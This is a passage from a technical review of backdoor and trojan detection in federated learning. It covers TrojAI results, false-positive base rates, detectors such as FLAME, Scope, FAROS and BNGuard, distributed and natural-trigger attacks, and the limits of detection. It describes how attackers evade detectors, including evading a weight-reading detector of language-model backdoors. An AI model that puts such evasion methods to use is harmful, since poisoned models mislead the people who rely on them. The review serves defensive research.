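The test on unfamiliar triggers was narrower than the one for MNTD. The discriminator trained on models with patch triggers from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels, and the new triggers were patches of 2×2, 2×7 and 7×7 pixels in other colours and positions. By round 20, it gave models with the new triggers an average probability of just over 60% of being backdoored, so their updates would keep almost 40% of their size. The probability rose in later rounds. Sundar and colleagues conclude that their method detects "all kinds of backdoored models", but they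 tested only patches. They report no results for semantic backdoors, faint triggers covering the whole picture, or attackers who try to make their updates look normal.

Asking clients for examples also reveals to malicious clients what sort of triggers the server is training on, so they can choose a different sort.

The discriminator also has few training examples relative to the size of its input, which is a whole model update. The CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, but if each group has ten clients, 100 rounds produce at most 2,000 examples. With so few examples, a classifier can easily pick up accidental differences between the two groups, and Sundar and colleagues don't explain how theirs avoids this.

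### The TrojAI competitions

The largest tests of trained detectors come from TrojAI, a programme started by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 20 rounds of competition. In a typical round, research teams received labelled clean and trojaned models and built a detector. The US standards institute, NIST, then ran it on models the teams had never seen. None of the rounds involved federated learning, but they show how well a trained detector works on new models.

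To measure how well detectors transfer between rounds, the organisers ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the other two rounds' models. One team's third-round detector did well on models from that round but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's detectors transferred better with each round, probably because the team had seen more kinds of model, but its fourth-round detectors still did only moderately well on third-round models.

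Familiar examples didn't guarantee success either. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treated each of a model's parameters as a possible clue, kept the 1,000 most informative ones and trained a simple linear classifier on them. The TrojAI report gives these AUCs for the method and for the best competing detector:

| Round and task | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
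|---|---|---|
| 10, finding objects in pictures | 96% | 96% |
| 11, classifying pictures | 99% | 96% |
| 13, finding objects in pictures | 52% | 93% |
| 14, choosing actions in a simulated environment | 100% | 100% |
| 15, answering questions | 97% | 99% |
| 16, choosing actions in a simulated environment | 89% | 100% |

The classifier was near-perfect in round 10 but no better than chance in round 13, although both rounds had the same task. Reese and colleagues, discussing another detector that failed in round 13, suggest that the triggers in that round may have been too varied to change the parameters in a consistent way.

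The way the method compares parameters suits federated learning well, because clients in a round all start from the same global model. Networks trained from different random starts can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, which makes them hard to compare parameter by parameter. Huster and colleagues had to sort the parameters of such models by size, which raised the AUC from 54% to 87% on one set of digit classifiers. Models adapted from a common ancestor mostly didn't need sorting, and subtracting the ancestor's parameters made the detector more reliable. A client's update is already the result of that subtraction, with the global model as the ancestor.

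However, the common ancestor changes every round, and the training conditions may change too. Reese and colleagues report that many TrojAI detectors worked well across different architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of training passes, the models' accuracy and the type of trigger. In a federation, the global model's accuracy rises over time, and some clients may train for longer than others. The server would have to include all this variation in the detector's training examples, or the detector might flag an unusual training schedule as a backdoor.

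A detector can avoid depending on examples by using a rule fixed in advance. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a rule that looks for a trigger phrase in a language model's parameters, without using any labelled set of poisoned models. Khilar froze the rule before testing it on newly designed triggers, so it could not have been tuned to them. The rule could identify one of the words or word fragments in the trigger phrase. But an adaptive attacker can still evade a detector that wasn't trained on examples. Keeping the backdoor out of the layers that the rule reads reduced the rule's success to 0 of 16 models.

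### When most alarms are false

False positives remained a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like triggers. How much they matter depends on how rare poisoned models are. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector flags 95% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. Of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flagged models that are poisoned is

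95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

The same detector looks much better when poisoned models are common:

| Poisoned models | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Most of Xu and colleagues' tests used equal numbers of trojaned and clean models, as in the first row. The AUC is the same in every row, so it doesn't show the problem. If clean and trojaned models' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 97% can catch about 85% of trojans at a 5% false-positive rate, but only about a third at 0.1%. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector that catches 95% of poisoned models needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for even half its alarms to be correct.

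Few experiments could confirm such a low false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues used 256 clean test models for most tasks, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have a rate of about 1%. Abad and colleagues also found in their review that researchers report too little about how defences behave when there is no attack.

The rarity of backdoored updates also affects the probabilities that Sundar and colleagues use to shrink updates. They train their discriminator on roughly equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, so when it gives an update a 95% probability of being backdoored, that figure assumes half of all updates are backdoored. If only one in 1,000 is, the same evidence implies a probability of about 2%. The server shouldn't treat the 95% figure as proof, but it may still want to shrink the update, because accepting a backdoor can do more harm than losing one client's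 work.

When a detector runs every round, the effect of a false alarm depends on how the server responds. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a server that tests only the global model would discard about 5% of clean rounds, which makes training about 5% longer. A server that tests ten updates separately and removes the flagged ones loses an average of one honest update every two rounds. If it instead discards the whole round whenever it flags any of the ten, it loses about 40% of clean rounds.

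Banning a client requires stronger evidence than one alarm. If one client in 1,000 is malicious and poisons every update, and the detector's errors are independent, a client flagged twice in a row has a 27% chance of being malicious, and one flagged three times has an 87% chance. With non-IID data, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest client with unusual pictures may trigger an alarm every time.

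An attacker can also improve its chances by submitting poisoned models repeatedly. With a 95% detection rate and independent errors, at least one of 20 poisoned models evades detection 64% of the time, and one is enough for model replacement.

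## Detectors built for one attack strategy

In every backdoor attack, the attacker chooses what activates the backdoor, such as a striped wall or a patch of pixels. The attacker separately chooses how to deliver it to the global model, for example with one enormous update or with many ordinary-looking ones. Andreina and colleagues suggested tuning validation functions to either choice. A detector tuned to the delivery could catch both trojans and semantic backdoors, because it doesn't depend on what activates them.

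But the attacker can change the delivery and keep the same backdoor. Li and Dai tested FLAME, which groups updates by direction, removes the outliers, shrinks the largest of the rest and adds noise. They varied the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step:

| Attacker's learning rate | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
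| 0.010 | 0% | 44% | 83% |
| 0.025 | 2% | 44% | 88% |
| 0.040 | 39% | 40% | 91% |
| 0.055 | 100% | 34% | 13% |

Anyone who tested FLAME only at the highest rate would conclude that it catches every malicious update, although it caught none at the lowest.

### The traces of three strategies

Model replacement leaves the most obvious trace. The scaled update is far longer than an honest one, and scaling also lowers the cosine similarity between the submitted model and the global model. If an honest update is perpendicular to the global model's parameter vector and a tenth as long, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995. Multiplying the update by 100 reduces it to 1/√(1 + 10²) ≈ 0.10. (Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that scaling increases this similarity, but the penalty they give the attacker, 1 minus the similarity, makes sense only if scaling lowers it.) *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports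 that the largest singular value of the network's largest layer, which is the most that layer can stretch an input, stays within a narrow range for honest clients and leaves that range when an attacker scales its update.

Constrain-and-scale and similar attacks keep the size and overall direction of an update normal. If most of the backdoor's change falls on a few of the model's millions of parameters, it barely affects a measure that covers all of them. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) therefore presents AlignIns, a detector that also examines the largest changes. It compares each update's overall direction with the global model's, then checks whether the update's largest changes have the same signs as most other clients' changes.

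Several malicious clients can split a backdoor between them, so that each sends a weaker update and the backdoor becomes strong only when the server adds the updates together. The best clue may then be their common goal, since clients training towards the same target label may return updates that resemble one another more than honest updates do. Wan and colleagues put FoolsGold in a category of defences that rely on this similarity.

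### Scope, a detector for constrained attacks

Scope is a 2025 detector designed specifically for constrained attacks. It comes from much the same team as an earlier detector by Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi Metrics Adaptively Identifies Backdoors in Federated Learning*. They found that straight-line distance becomes meaningless for updates with so many parameters, and combined it with two other distances. Scope instead alters the updates before comparing them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, describe three steps:

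1. Normalise each update, parameter by parameter. (They give no formula for this.)
2. Raise the size of every number to a fixed power φ and keep its sign, which magnifies large changes relative to small ones.
3. Choose one "dominant" update and build a cluster outwards from it. The server averages the updates in the cluster and discards the others.

This invented example shows what the second step does. An update has only ten parameters, and in a typical honest update each of them has a normalised change of 1. One honest client has unusual data, so half of its changes are 1.27 and the other half 0.73. A malicious client matches the typical update in nine parameters, but its tenth change is 2. These are their cosine distances from the typical update:

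| Power φ | Honest client with unusual data | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.371 |

Cubing magnifies one big difference more than many small ones, so it can separate the two clients when ordinary cosine distance can't. However, an honest client whose data strongly affected a single parameter would look just like the attacker. A higher power also moves every unusual honest client further from the rest, which is why Hu and colleagues object to fixing φ in advance.

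Their own detector, FAROS, sets the power anew in each round:

φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) × e^(−kD)

D is the variance of the updates' cosine distances from their average, and k is a constant. If the updates are all about equally far from the average, D is close to 0 and φ is close to its maximum, in case an attacker is imitating honest clients. As D grows, φ falls towards 1. With a maximum of 3, for example, φ is 1.74 when kD is 1 and 1.10 when kD is 3.

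FAROS also replaces Scope's single starting point, which could be a malicious or unusual update, with the average of several updates close to all the others. It then keeps a fixed number of the updates nearest to that average. Because that number is fixed, FAROS can discard updates even when nobody is attacking, so it would need a cut-off to serve as a validation function.

Hu and colleagues compared the two detectors with 200 clients, 20 of them per round, and non-IID data. Besides model replacement and constrain-and-scale, they used an attack that combines rare natural inputs with a strict limit on how far the attacker's model may move. Backdoor accuracy was:

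| Dataset and attack | No defence | Multi-Krum | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, model replacement | 65.2% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | 13.9% | 26.8% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rare inputs with a limit | 63.7% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Digits, model replacement | 95.7% | 35.9% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Digits, constrain-and-scale | 53.2% | 14.2% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
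| Digits, rare inputs with a limit | 88.4% | 30.0% | 16.1% | 3.8% |

Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, worked against crude scaling on CIFAR-10 but did little against the constrained attack, whose updates look normal by that measure. Scope did well against both and reduced main-task accuracy by at most about three percentage points. So, at least in this setup, tuning a detector to constrained attacks needn't make it worse at catching cruder ones.

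The constrain-and-scale result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence, though, because the attack reached only 13.9% without any defence. The digits are a better test. Hu and colleagues report only the final backdoor accuracy, but a designer of a validation function needs to know how many honest and malicious updates Scope removed.

FAROS's advantage over Scope is uncertain. For the limited attack on digits, the paper's table gives 16.1% for Scope and 3.8% for FAROS, but its text gives 6.1% and 5.8%. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the same attack, backdoor accuracy was 6.0% with Scope, 8.2% with only the adjustable power added, 6.9% with only the new starting point, and 4.4% with both. Hu and colleagues justify the adjustable power by describing an attacker who alternates between stealth and force, but they didn't test against such an attacker.

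### The distributed backdoor attack

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed splitting a trojan's trigger among several malicious clients. For images, the trigger is four short bars of pixels. Each of four clients trains on pictures containing only one of the bars, and the attacker later activates the backdoor with all four. Xie and colleagues reported that this backdoor was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one planted by a single client using the whole trigger.

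That comparison changes the number of attackers as well as the trigger. Lian and colleagues separated the two effects in 875 training runs by adding a third arrangement, in which four clients all use the complete trigger. Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed backdoor accuracy by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. When they approximately reproduced one of the original experiments, a single attacker who attacked four times did almost as well as four attackers with the complete trigger.

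Splitting didn't help the attackers pass detectors either. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients among 100:

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy, complete trigger | Backdoor accuracy, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, complete | Malicious updates accepted, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5% | 4% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 22% | 17% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 64% | 58% |
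| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |

Other results support this. TAG and FedGame both stopped the split-trigger attack in their own tests. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports three settings on pictures of clothing, in which FoolsGold kept backdoor accuracy at about 3% for an ordinary patch and 6% to 8% for a split trigger. The attackers' updates apparently still resembled one another even though the attackers used different pieces of the trigger. The detector by Huang and colleagues was much less stable in the same experiment, with split-trigger backdoor accuracy of 20%, 11% and 91%, compared with 74%, 23% and 61% without a defence.

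*Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier detectors for not considering distributed attacks, and proposes one that judges a model layer by layer instead of as a whole. Judging layers separately may be a good idea for other reasons, but if most of a distributed attack's strength comes from the number of attackers, a designer should worry more about several clients cooperating than about the trigger being split into pieces.

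Splitting the trigger does matter for detectors that reconstruct it. In models trained on a split trigger, the most effective single piece worked at a median of 86% of the full trigger's rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A search for the smallest mask might therefore find one piece and miss the others. When Lian and colleagues repaired models with Neural Cleanse, the pieces and the full trigger became less effective together. If the pieces were far apart, however, the repaired model still had a backdoor accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 35.4% for a complete trigger. Lian and colleagues also checked 15 papers that use the distributed attack as a baseline, and none had tested whether individual pieces still worked.

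Andreina and colleagues left open whether BaFFLe could resist this attack, and there is still no direct answer. Lian and colleagues' table of representative defences and the distributed attacks tried on them doesn't include BaFFLe. Since BaFFLe tests only the combined model, it should do about as well against a split trigger as against any other trojan that the same clients deliver in the same rounds. It should also have the same weakness if those clients work gradually.

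### What remains visible under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides most traces of how an attack was delivered. Suppose ten honest clients send updates of length 1 in perpendicular directions, which is roughly how independent updates behave with millions of parameters. Their sum has length √10 ≈ 3.2. If one client scales its update by 100, the sum has length √(9 + 100²) ≈ 100, so the server can tell that a client scaled its update, but not which one. If a malicious client instead sends an update of length 1, the sum still has length of about 3.2.

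Averaging almost erases the trace that Scope looks for. In the earlier example, the malicious client's tenth change was 2 instead of 1. Averaging it with nine typical updates gives 1.1, and the distance from a typical update after cubing falls from 0.371 to 0.005. There are also no other updates from the same round to compare the average with, only the combined updates from earlier rounds.

A test of the combined model can still measure anything the finished backdoor changes, including per-class errors, hidden-layer activity, a planted marker or the size of the smallest working mask. Lian and colleagues describe attacks in which malicious clients coordinate so that each update looks harmless while the sum stays the same. This defeats a filter that examines one update at a time but doesn't change the combined model, which gives tests of the combined model an advantage. However, Lian and colleagues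 note that it is largely unknown whether those tests would catch such attacks.

The server can also limit the size of updates, which is one trace of how an attack is delivered, even when secure aggregation hides the updates themselves. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hammer and Anvil* that norm clipping works well with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let each client prove that its update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

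### Combining detection with repair

Researchers often criticise narrow detectors. Huang and colleagues write that most defences based on statistical differences work only against specific attacks. *SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) lists the same fault among the main failings of existing work. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of defences against attacks that damage the whole model, since a server doesn't know in advance which strategy it will face.

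A narrow detector can still be useful. Blocking scaled updates takes little computation and forces the attacker to use more clients or more rounds. But running a separate detector for every known strategy increases the total number of false positives. Five independent detectors that each flag 5% of clean models would together flag 23%.

Fenaux and colleagues propose combining a detector with a repair step instead. They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. If the deviation is large, the "anvil" stops the attack: detectors can easily recognise malicious updates as outliers, or robust averaging rules can limit their influence. A small deviation plants the backdoor only weakly, so further training on clean data, the "hammer", can remove it.

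Each method alone misses attacks in part of the range of δ. Suppose a detector stops every attack with δ above 5, and repair removes every backdoor with δ below 3. Attacks with δ between 3 and 5 still get through. If repair worked up to 6, there would be no gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of methods closes the gap, but they don't prove it.

The repair step trains the global model for 100 passes on 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than one client holds. The learning rate rises and falls on a schedule, and the server caps the size of the training steps because the model often broke down without a cap. The defender can't measure backdoor accuracy, so it doesn't know when the backdoor is gone. In the experiments, it was safe to keep the version with the highest main-task accuracy.

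The tests assumed an honest majority and an unusually strong adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and its settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. This attacker defeated all seven of the single or previously combined defences that Fenaux and colleagues tested, using between one and four malicious clients out of 20. (They count 13 defences as broken, but for the other six, including MARS and AlignIns, they designed attacks without running them.) Adding repair made three detectors much stronger. On CIFAR-10, with eight of the 20 clients malicious, the results were:

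| Detector combined with repair | Malicious clients needed to defeat the detector alone | Backdoor accuracy with repair | Main-task accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' detector | 4 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Results on handwritten digits and on non-IID data were similar, with backdoor accuracy between 12% and 38%. Against the distributed backdoor attack, all three combinations kept backdoor accuracy below 4%. According to the paper's text, the evaluation also covered constrain-and-scale, the kind of attack Scope was designed for, but the results table has no row for it.

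Fenaux and colleagues call these three combinations undefeated, but they count an attack as a failure whenever backdoor accuracy stays below 50%, and a backdoor that works on a third of triggered pictures could still be useful to an attacker. The three combinations also lowered main-task accuracy by between five and ten percentage points, from 84.6% without a defence. Three other combinations failed, so choosing one method of each type is not sufficient. With norm clipping and repair, four malicious clients were enough for 67.9% backdoor accuracy, and with either of two median-based rules, two were enough for more than 84%.

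A single number for deviation also leaves out how the difference is distributed across parameters, which Scope exploits. Two updates can be equally far from the average even if one spreads its difference over the whole model and the other concentrates it in a few parameters. A detector's limit depends on which measure it uses as well as on how large δ is.

The successful combinations all need access to individual updates, so they can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation. Norm clipping and repair would both still work, and together they raised the number of malicious clients needed from one to four. The server could also run BaFFLe's test on the combined model before repairing it, which might catch some attacks too small for clipping to stop and too large for repair to remove. Fenaux and colleagues didn't test a combination of this kind.

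## Triggers that fit neither type, and proved limits on detection

Tuning a validation function to trojans makes sense only if trojans share a property that semantic backdoors lack. By definition, a trojan's inputs never occur naturally, whereas a semantic backdoor's sometimes do. In the standard examples, someone also has to alter a trojan's inputs, and the alteration looks artificial. Several newer attacks have only some of these three properties, so a detector that relies on one of them may miss a backdoor that lacks it.

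### Rare natural inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues study "edge-case" backdoors, whose inputs are natural but very unlikely to be in anyone's training or test data. Formally, every backdoor input x must satisfy P(x) ≤ p for some small p > 0. One backdoor makes a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Others make a digit classifier label sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and a text classifier label admiring tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

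CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so for a validator with CIFAR-10 pictures this semantic backdoor might as well be a trojan.

In the main comparison of defences, a malicious client took part once every ten rounds. When it only trained on the mislabelled planes, Krum and Multi-Krum blocked the backdoor, but norm clipping and a rule based on the geometric median didn't. When it also kept its model within a set distance of the global one, all four defences failed. Krum made this attack stronger, because it adopts a single update and sometimes selected the attacker's.

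The researchers also gave some of the Southwest pictures, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of these pictures, but it was still fairly strong when they held half. How well a backdoor survives therefore depends on how common its inputs are, with no sharp change at the boundary between the two types.

Defences that blocked the attack using Southwest planes also rejected updates from honest clients. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest pictures, Krum never selected their updates. Multi-Krum selected one only when several of these clients took part in the same round. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline. Krum rejected its updates, and the global model classified those planes poorly. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues propose no defence of their own and leave open whether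 a good one exists.

### Objects edited into photographs

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested triggers that look as if they belong in the picture. Sunglasses make a hair-colour classifier output "black", and a small blue hat above a stop sign makes a traffic-sign classifier label the stop sign as a different sign. The researchers used an image-editing model to add both objects to existing photographs.

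The sunglasses trigger is hard to classify. The attacker generates the inputs, as in a trojan attack, but people in sunglasses also appear in ordinary data. A blue hat on a stop sign is closer to a trojan trigger because almost no real stop signs have one.

There were eight clients, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Herath and colleagues compared a plain attack, which trains on a mixture of clean and triggered pictures, with one they call SABLE. SABLE also keeps the malicious update close to the global model and makes the hidden layers respond differently to a picture with and without the trigger. Backdoor accuracy was:

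| Defence | Faces, ResNet-18: plain | Faces, ResNet-18: SABLE | Faces, VGG-16: plain | Faces, VGG-16: SABLE | Signs, VGG-16: plain | Signs, VGG-16: SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 81.3% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 84.7% | 83.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 94.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 80.2% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
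| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 57.6% | 78.1% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

None of the defences removed the backdoor. FilterFL, a recent method that tries to filter backdoor components out of the updates, also lowered main-task accuracy on traffic signs. Even with no attackers, accuracy was 78.9% with FilterFL and 96.8% with plain averaging.

Herath and colleagues' experiments don't show that tests on corner patches substantially underestimate the threat, as they conclude, because both attacks used the same natural triggers and neither used a patch. The table shows the effect of SABLE's training method, especially against Multi-Krum, but not the effect of the natural trigger. They also don't report how often a clean model labels the edited faces "black", so some of the reported successes may be ordinary mistakes caused by dark glasses.

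All the defences in the table work on updates, and none runs the model on clients' own pictures. Testing the model on those pictures might make natural triggers easier to detect than artificial ones. Suppose that one face in 50 wears sunglasses, and that a validator has 1,000 photographs divided equally among the four hair colours. About 15 of them will show people with sunglasses whose hair isn't black. If the backdoor works on 80% of these, the model will mislabel 12 more people as having black hair, which raises BaFFLe's target-focused error for that class by about four percentage points. None of the validator's photographs would contain an artificial trigger such as a corner patch.

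SABLE also lowered main-task accuracy in some settings. With Multi-Krum and ResNet-18, accuracy on faces was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only honest clients took part. Herath and colleagues suggest basing future defences on meaningful features and hidden-layer changes instead of distances between updates, but they don't build such a defence.

### The same trigger in two colours

Even a single trigger doesn't give a single result. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, put black or white masks and sunglasses on faces and kept everything else the same. Two of ten clients were malicious. The attack either turned black hair into "blond" or blond hair into "black", with these backdoor accuracies:

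| Trigger and target label | Plain attack, no defence: black | Plain attack, no defence: white | SABLE, Multi-Krum: black | SABLE, Multi-Krum: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, "blond" | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Sunglasses, "blond" | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Mask, "black" | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses, "black" | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

In all eight comparisons, the white mask worked better for "blond" and the black mask worked better for "black". If colour made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in 256 tries. The gaps range from 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives about 3 to 7. The largest gap is unreliable because the black mask's result had a standard deviation of 35 points across measurements.

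One possible explanation is that a white mask adds light pixels near the hair, which could push even a clean model towards "blond". *Color Matters* doesn't report results for a clean model, so it can't separate this effect from a stronger backdoor. Either way, testing a defence with one colour could overestimate its performance against the other by several points. Multi-Krum was the only defence in the study, and it wasn't tested against the plain attack, so its effect is also unclear.

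### Inputs from outside the task

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues excluded inputs with probability zero from their definition because earlier research had found them easier to detect than rare ones. Xu, Zhang and Hu, the designers of AlignIns, tested such inputs in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*. Their attacker gives the target label to pictures unrelated to the task. In the main experiments, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs learned to give that label to handwritten digits. An equivalent attack on a traffic-sign classifier would make it give the target label to a tree or a house number.

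An unaltered tree triggers this backdoor, so it lacks the tampering that seems most typical of a trojan. Whether it is formally a trojan or a semantic backdoor depends on how the natural distribution D is defined. If D contains only pictures of traffic signs, pictures of trees have probability zero and the backdoor is a trojan. If D contains everything a car's camera might pass to the classifier, the backdoor is semantic.

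The basic attack was easy to detect. With four malicious clients out of 20, Multi-Krum accepted only 5.5% of the malicious updates and FLAME 4.5%. When the malicious models imitated honest ones in both size and direction, Multi-Krum accepted 60.5% of malicious updates but only 47.4% of honest ones, and FLAME accepted 63.3% of malicious updates and 60.7% of honest ones. Backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67% with the geometric-median rule and above 99% with the other seven existing defences.

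Unlike the other three studies, this one also proposes a detector, BNGuard. Unrelated pictures shift the running averages in batch-normalisation layers, so BNGuard reads these averages from the first such layer of each client's model, summarises them in four numbers, splits the clients into two clusters and discards the smaller one. Averaged over three settings, it accepted 1.5% of malicious updates and rejected 0.8% of honest ones. It missed more than half of the malicious updates when it used a middle layer, the last layer or all the layers together, probably because deeper layers blur the difference between the two kinds of picture.

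BNGuard still worked in a larger federation of 100 clients with non-IID data, where it accepted 3.5% of malicious updates and backdoor accuracy was 9.8%. But it needs access to individual models, an honest majority and a network with batch normalisation. It always splits clients into two clusters, so it would discard some honest clients in a round without attackers. Xu, Zhang and Hu report no results for such rounds or for attackers who know about BNGuard.

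The BNGuard experiments also didn't include ordinary trojans, which the method may well fail to detect. In the attack they tested, 30% of a malicious client's pictures were unrelated to the task. If the client instead added a 4×4 patch to 30% of its 32×32-pixel photographs, it would change only about 0.5% of its pixels, and the running averages might hardly move. A detector tuned to one kind of "unnatural" input may therefore miss another.

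### From corner patches to other triggers

The two questions that seem to distinguish trojans from semantic backdoors get different answers for these inputs:

| Backdoor input | Does it occur in the task's ordinary data? | Does someone have to alter the scene or picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest plane | Very rarely | No |
| Face with sunglasses | Yes | Not if the person wears them anyway |
| Stop sign with a blue hat | Almost never | Yes |
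| Handwritten digit given to a photo classifier | Depends on what counts as ordinary data | No |
| Photograph with a corner patch | Practically never | Yes |

A designer therefore can't assume that a detector that catches corner patches will also catch every other trigger that validators lack. The best evidence comes from tests of the same detector on several triggers in the same setup. BackdoorIndicator caught pixel patterns more often than rare natural inputs, whereas Coward did almost equally well on every type. This difference probably comes from what each detector measures, and it would have been hard to predict without the tests.

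Most defences haven't had such tests. Abad and colleagues found in their review that researchers typically used three datasets and one to five attacks. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Only nine papers measured how well the attack hid its trigger or its other traces. About 58% of the defences considered an adaptive attacker, although Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that this almost never happens.

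The reviewers also ran about 3,000 experiments on 15 defences for centrally trained image models. On CIFAR-100, two defences cut backdoor accuracy to 1% or less for localised triggers while main-task accuracy stayed between 60% and 70%. The same kind of inspection failed against Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors also found backdoors based on simple patches but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

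Easier tests are still necessary, because one of the 15 defences left backdoor accuracy at 93.8% for an ordinary patch. Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which they admit may understate what some of them can do. They also repeated one experiment ten times, and backdoor accuracy fluctuated a lot for more than half of the defences, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a defence works, even against a corner patch.

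### Adversarial examples imply backdoors

Testing on more triggers can't settle whether some backdoor would escape every detector. Several theorems address this question, starting with one in *Attack of the Tails* about adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that makes a model give the wrong label even without a backdoor.

The theorem covers fully connected networks with a common activation function (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and layers that never magnify the distance between two inputs. It takes a list of ordinary examples and a list of backdoor inputs, and makes two further assumptions:

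- For each backdoor input, a change smaller than ε makes the original model give the target label.
- At some layer, no example's activations are a weighted sum of the other examples' activations. This requires the layer to receive at least as many numbers as there are examples.

Under these assumptions, someone can change the weights of that one layer so that the model gives the target label to the unaltered backdoor inputs and exactly the same outputs as before on the listed ordinary examples. The size of the change is at most

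ε × √(number of backdoor inputs) / ρ

where ρ is small if the examples' activations are close to being weighted sums of one another. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.4 for four backdoor inputs and 2 for a hundred. The original layer can have a size of at most 1, so in the second case the theorem allows a change twice as large as the layer itself, which a detector might easily notice.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. That is true of one kind of defence, making a model in which nobody could plant a backdoor. The theorem shows that a backdoor exists, not that it is hard to detect. It also guarantees unchanged outputs only on the listed examples. An attacker can list its own 500 photographs but not the other clients', so error rates on the other clients' photographs may still change.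 The theorem is therefore compatible with BaFFLe's main argument, that an attacker can't tune its model to data it doesn't have.

### Two results on the difficulty of detection

The same paper has two propositions about detection. The first concerns a defender who knows the correct output for every input and wants to check whether a network's output ever differs from it. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP.

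The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. With ten clauses, and inputs of 0 for false and 1 for true, the network outputs

max(number of satisfied clauses − 9, 0)

The network outputs 1 if all ten clauses hold and 0 otherwise. It differs from a network that always outputs 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a perfect backdoor detector would also solve every such puzzle.

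NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual instances are easy. The problem in the proposition also differs from the one a validator faces. Every real classifier mislabels some inputs, and a validator must determine whether an attacker caused any of those errors. It can also tolerate a few wrong verdicts.

The second proposition is meant to show that a search can miss a backdoor confined to a tiny region of possible inputs. It compares two simple networks. One outputs 0 for every picture. The other outputs the amount by which the average pixel value exceeds a threshold, or 0 if it doesn't exceed it. Below the threshold, both networks output 0 even when the picture changes slightly, so a search guided by changes in the output has no direction to take there.

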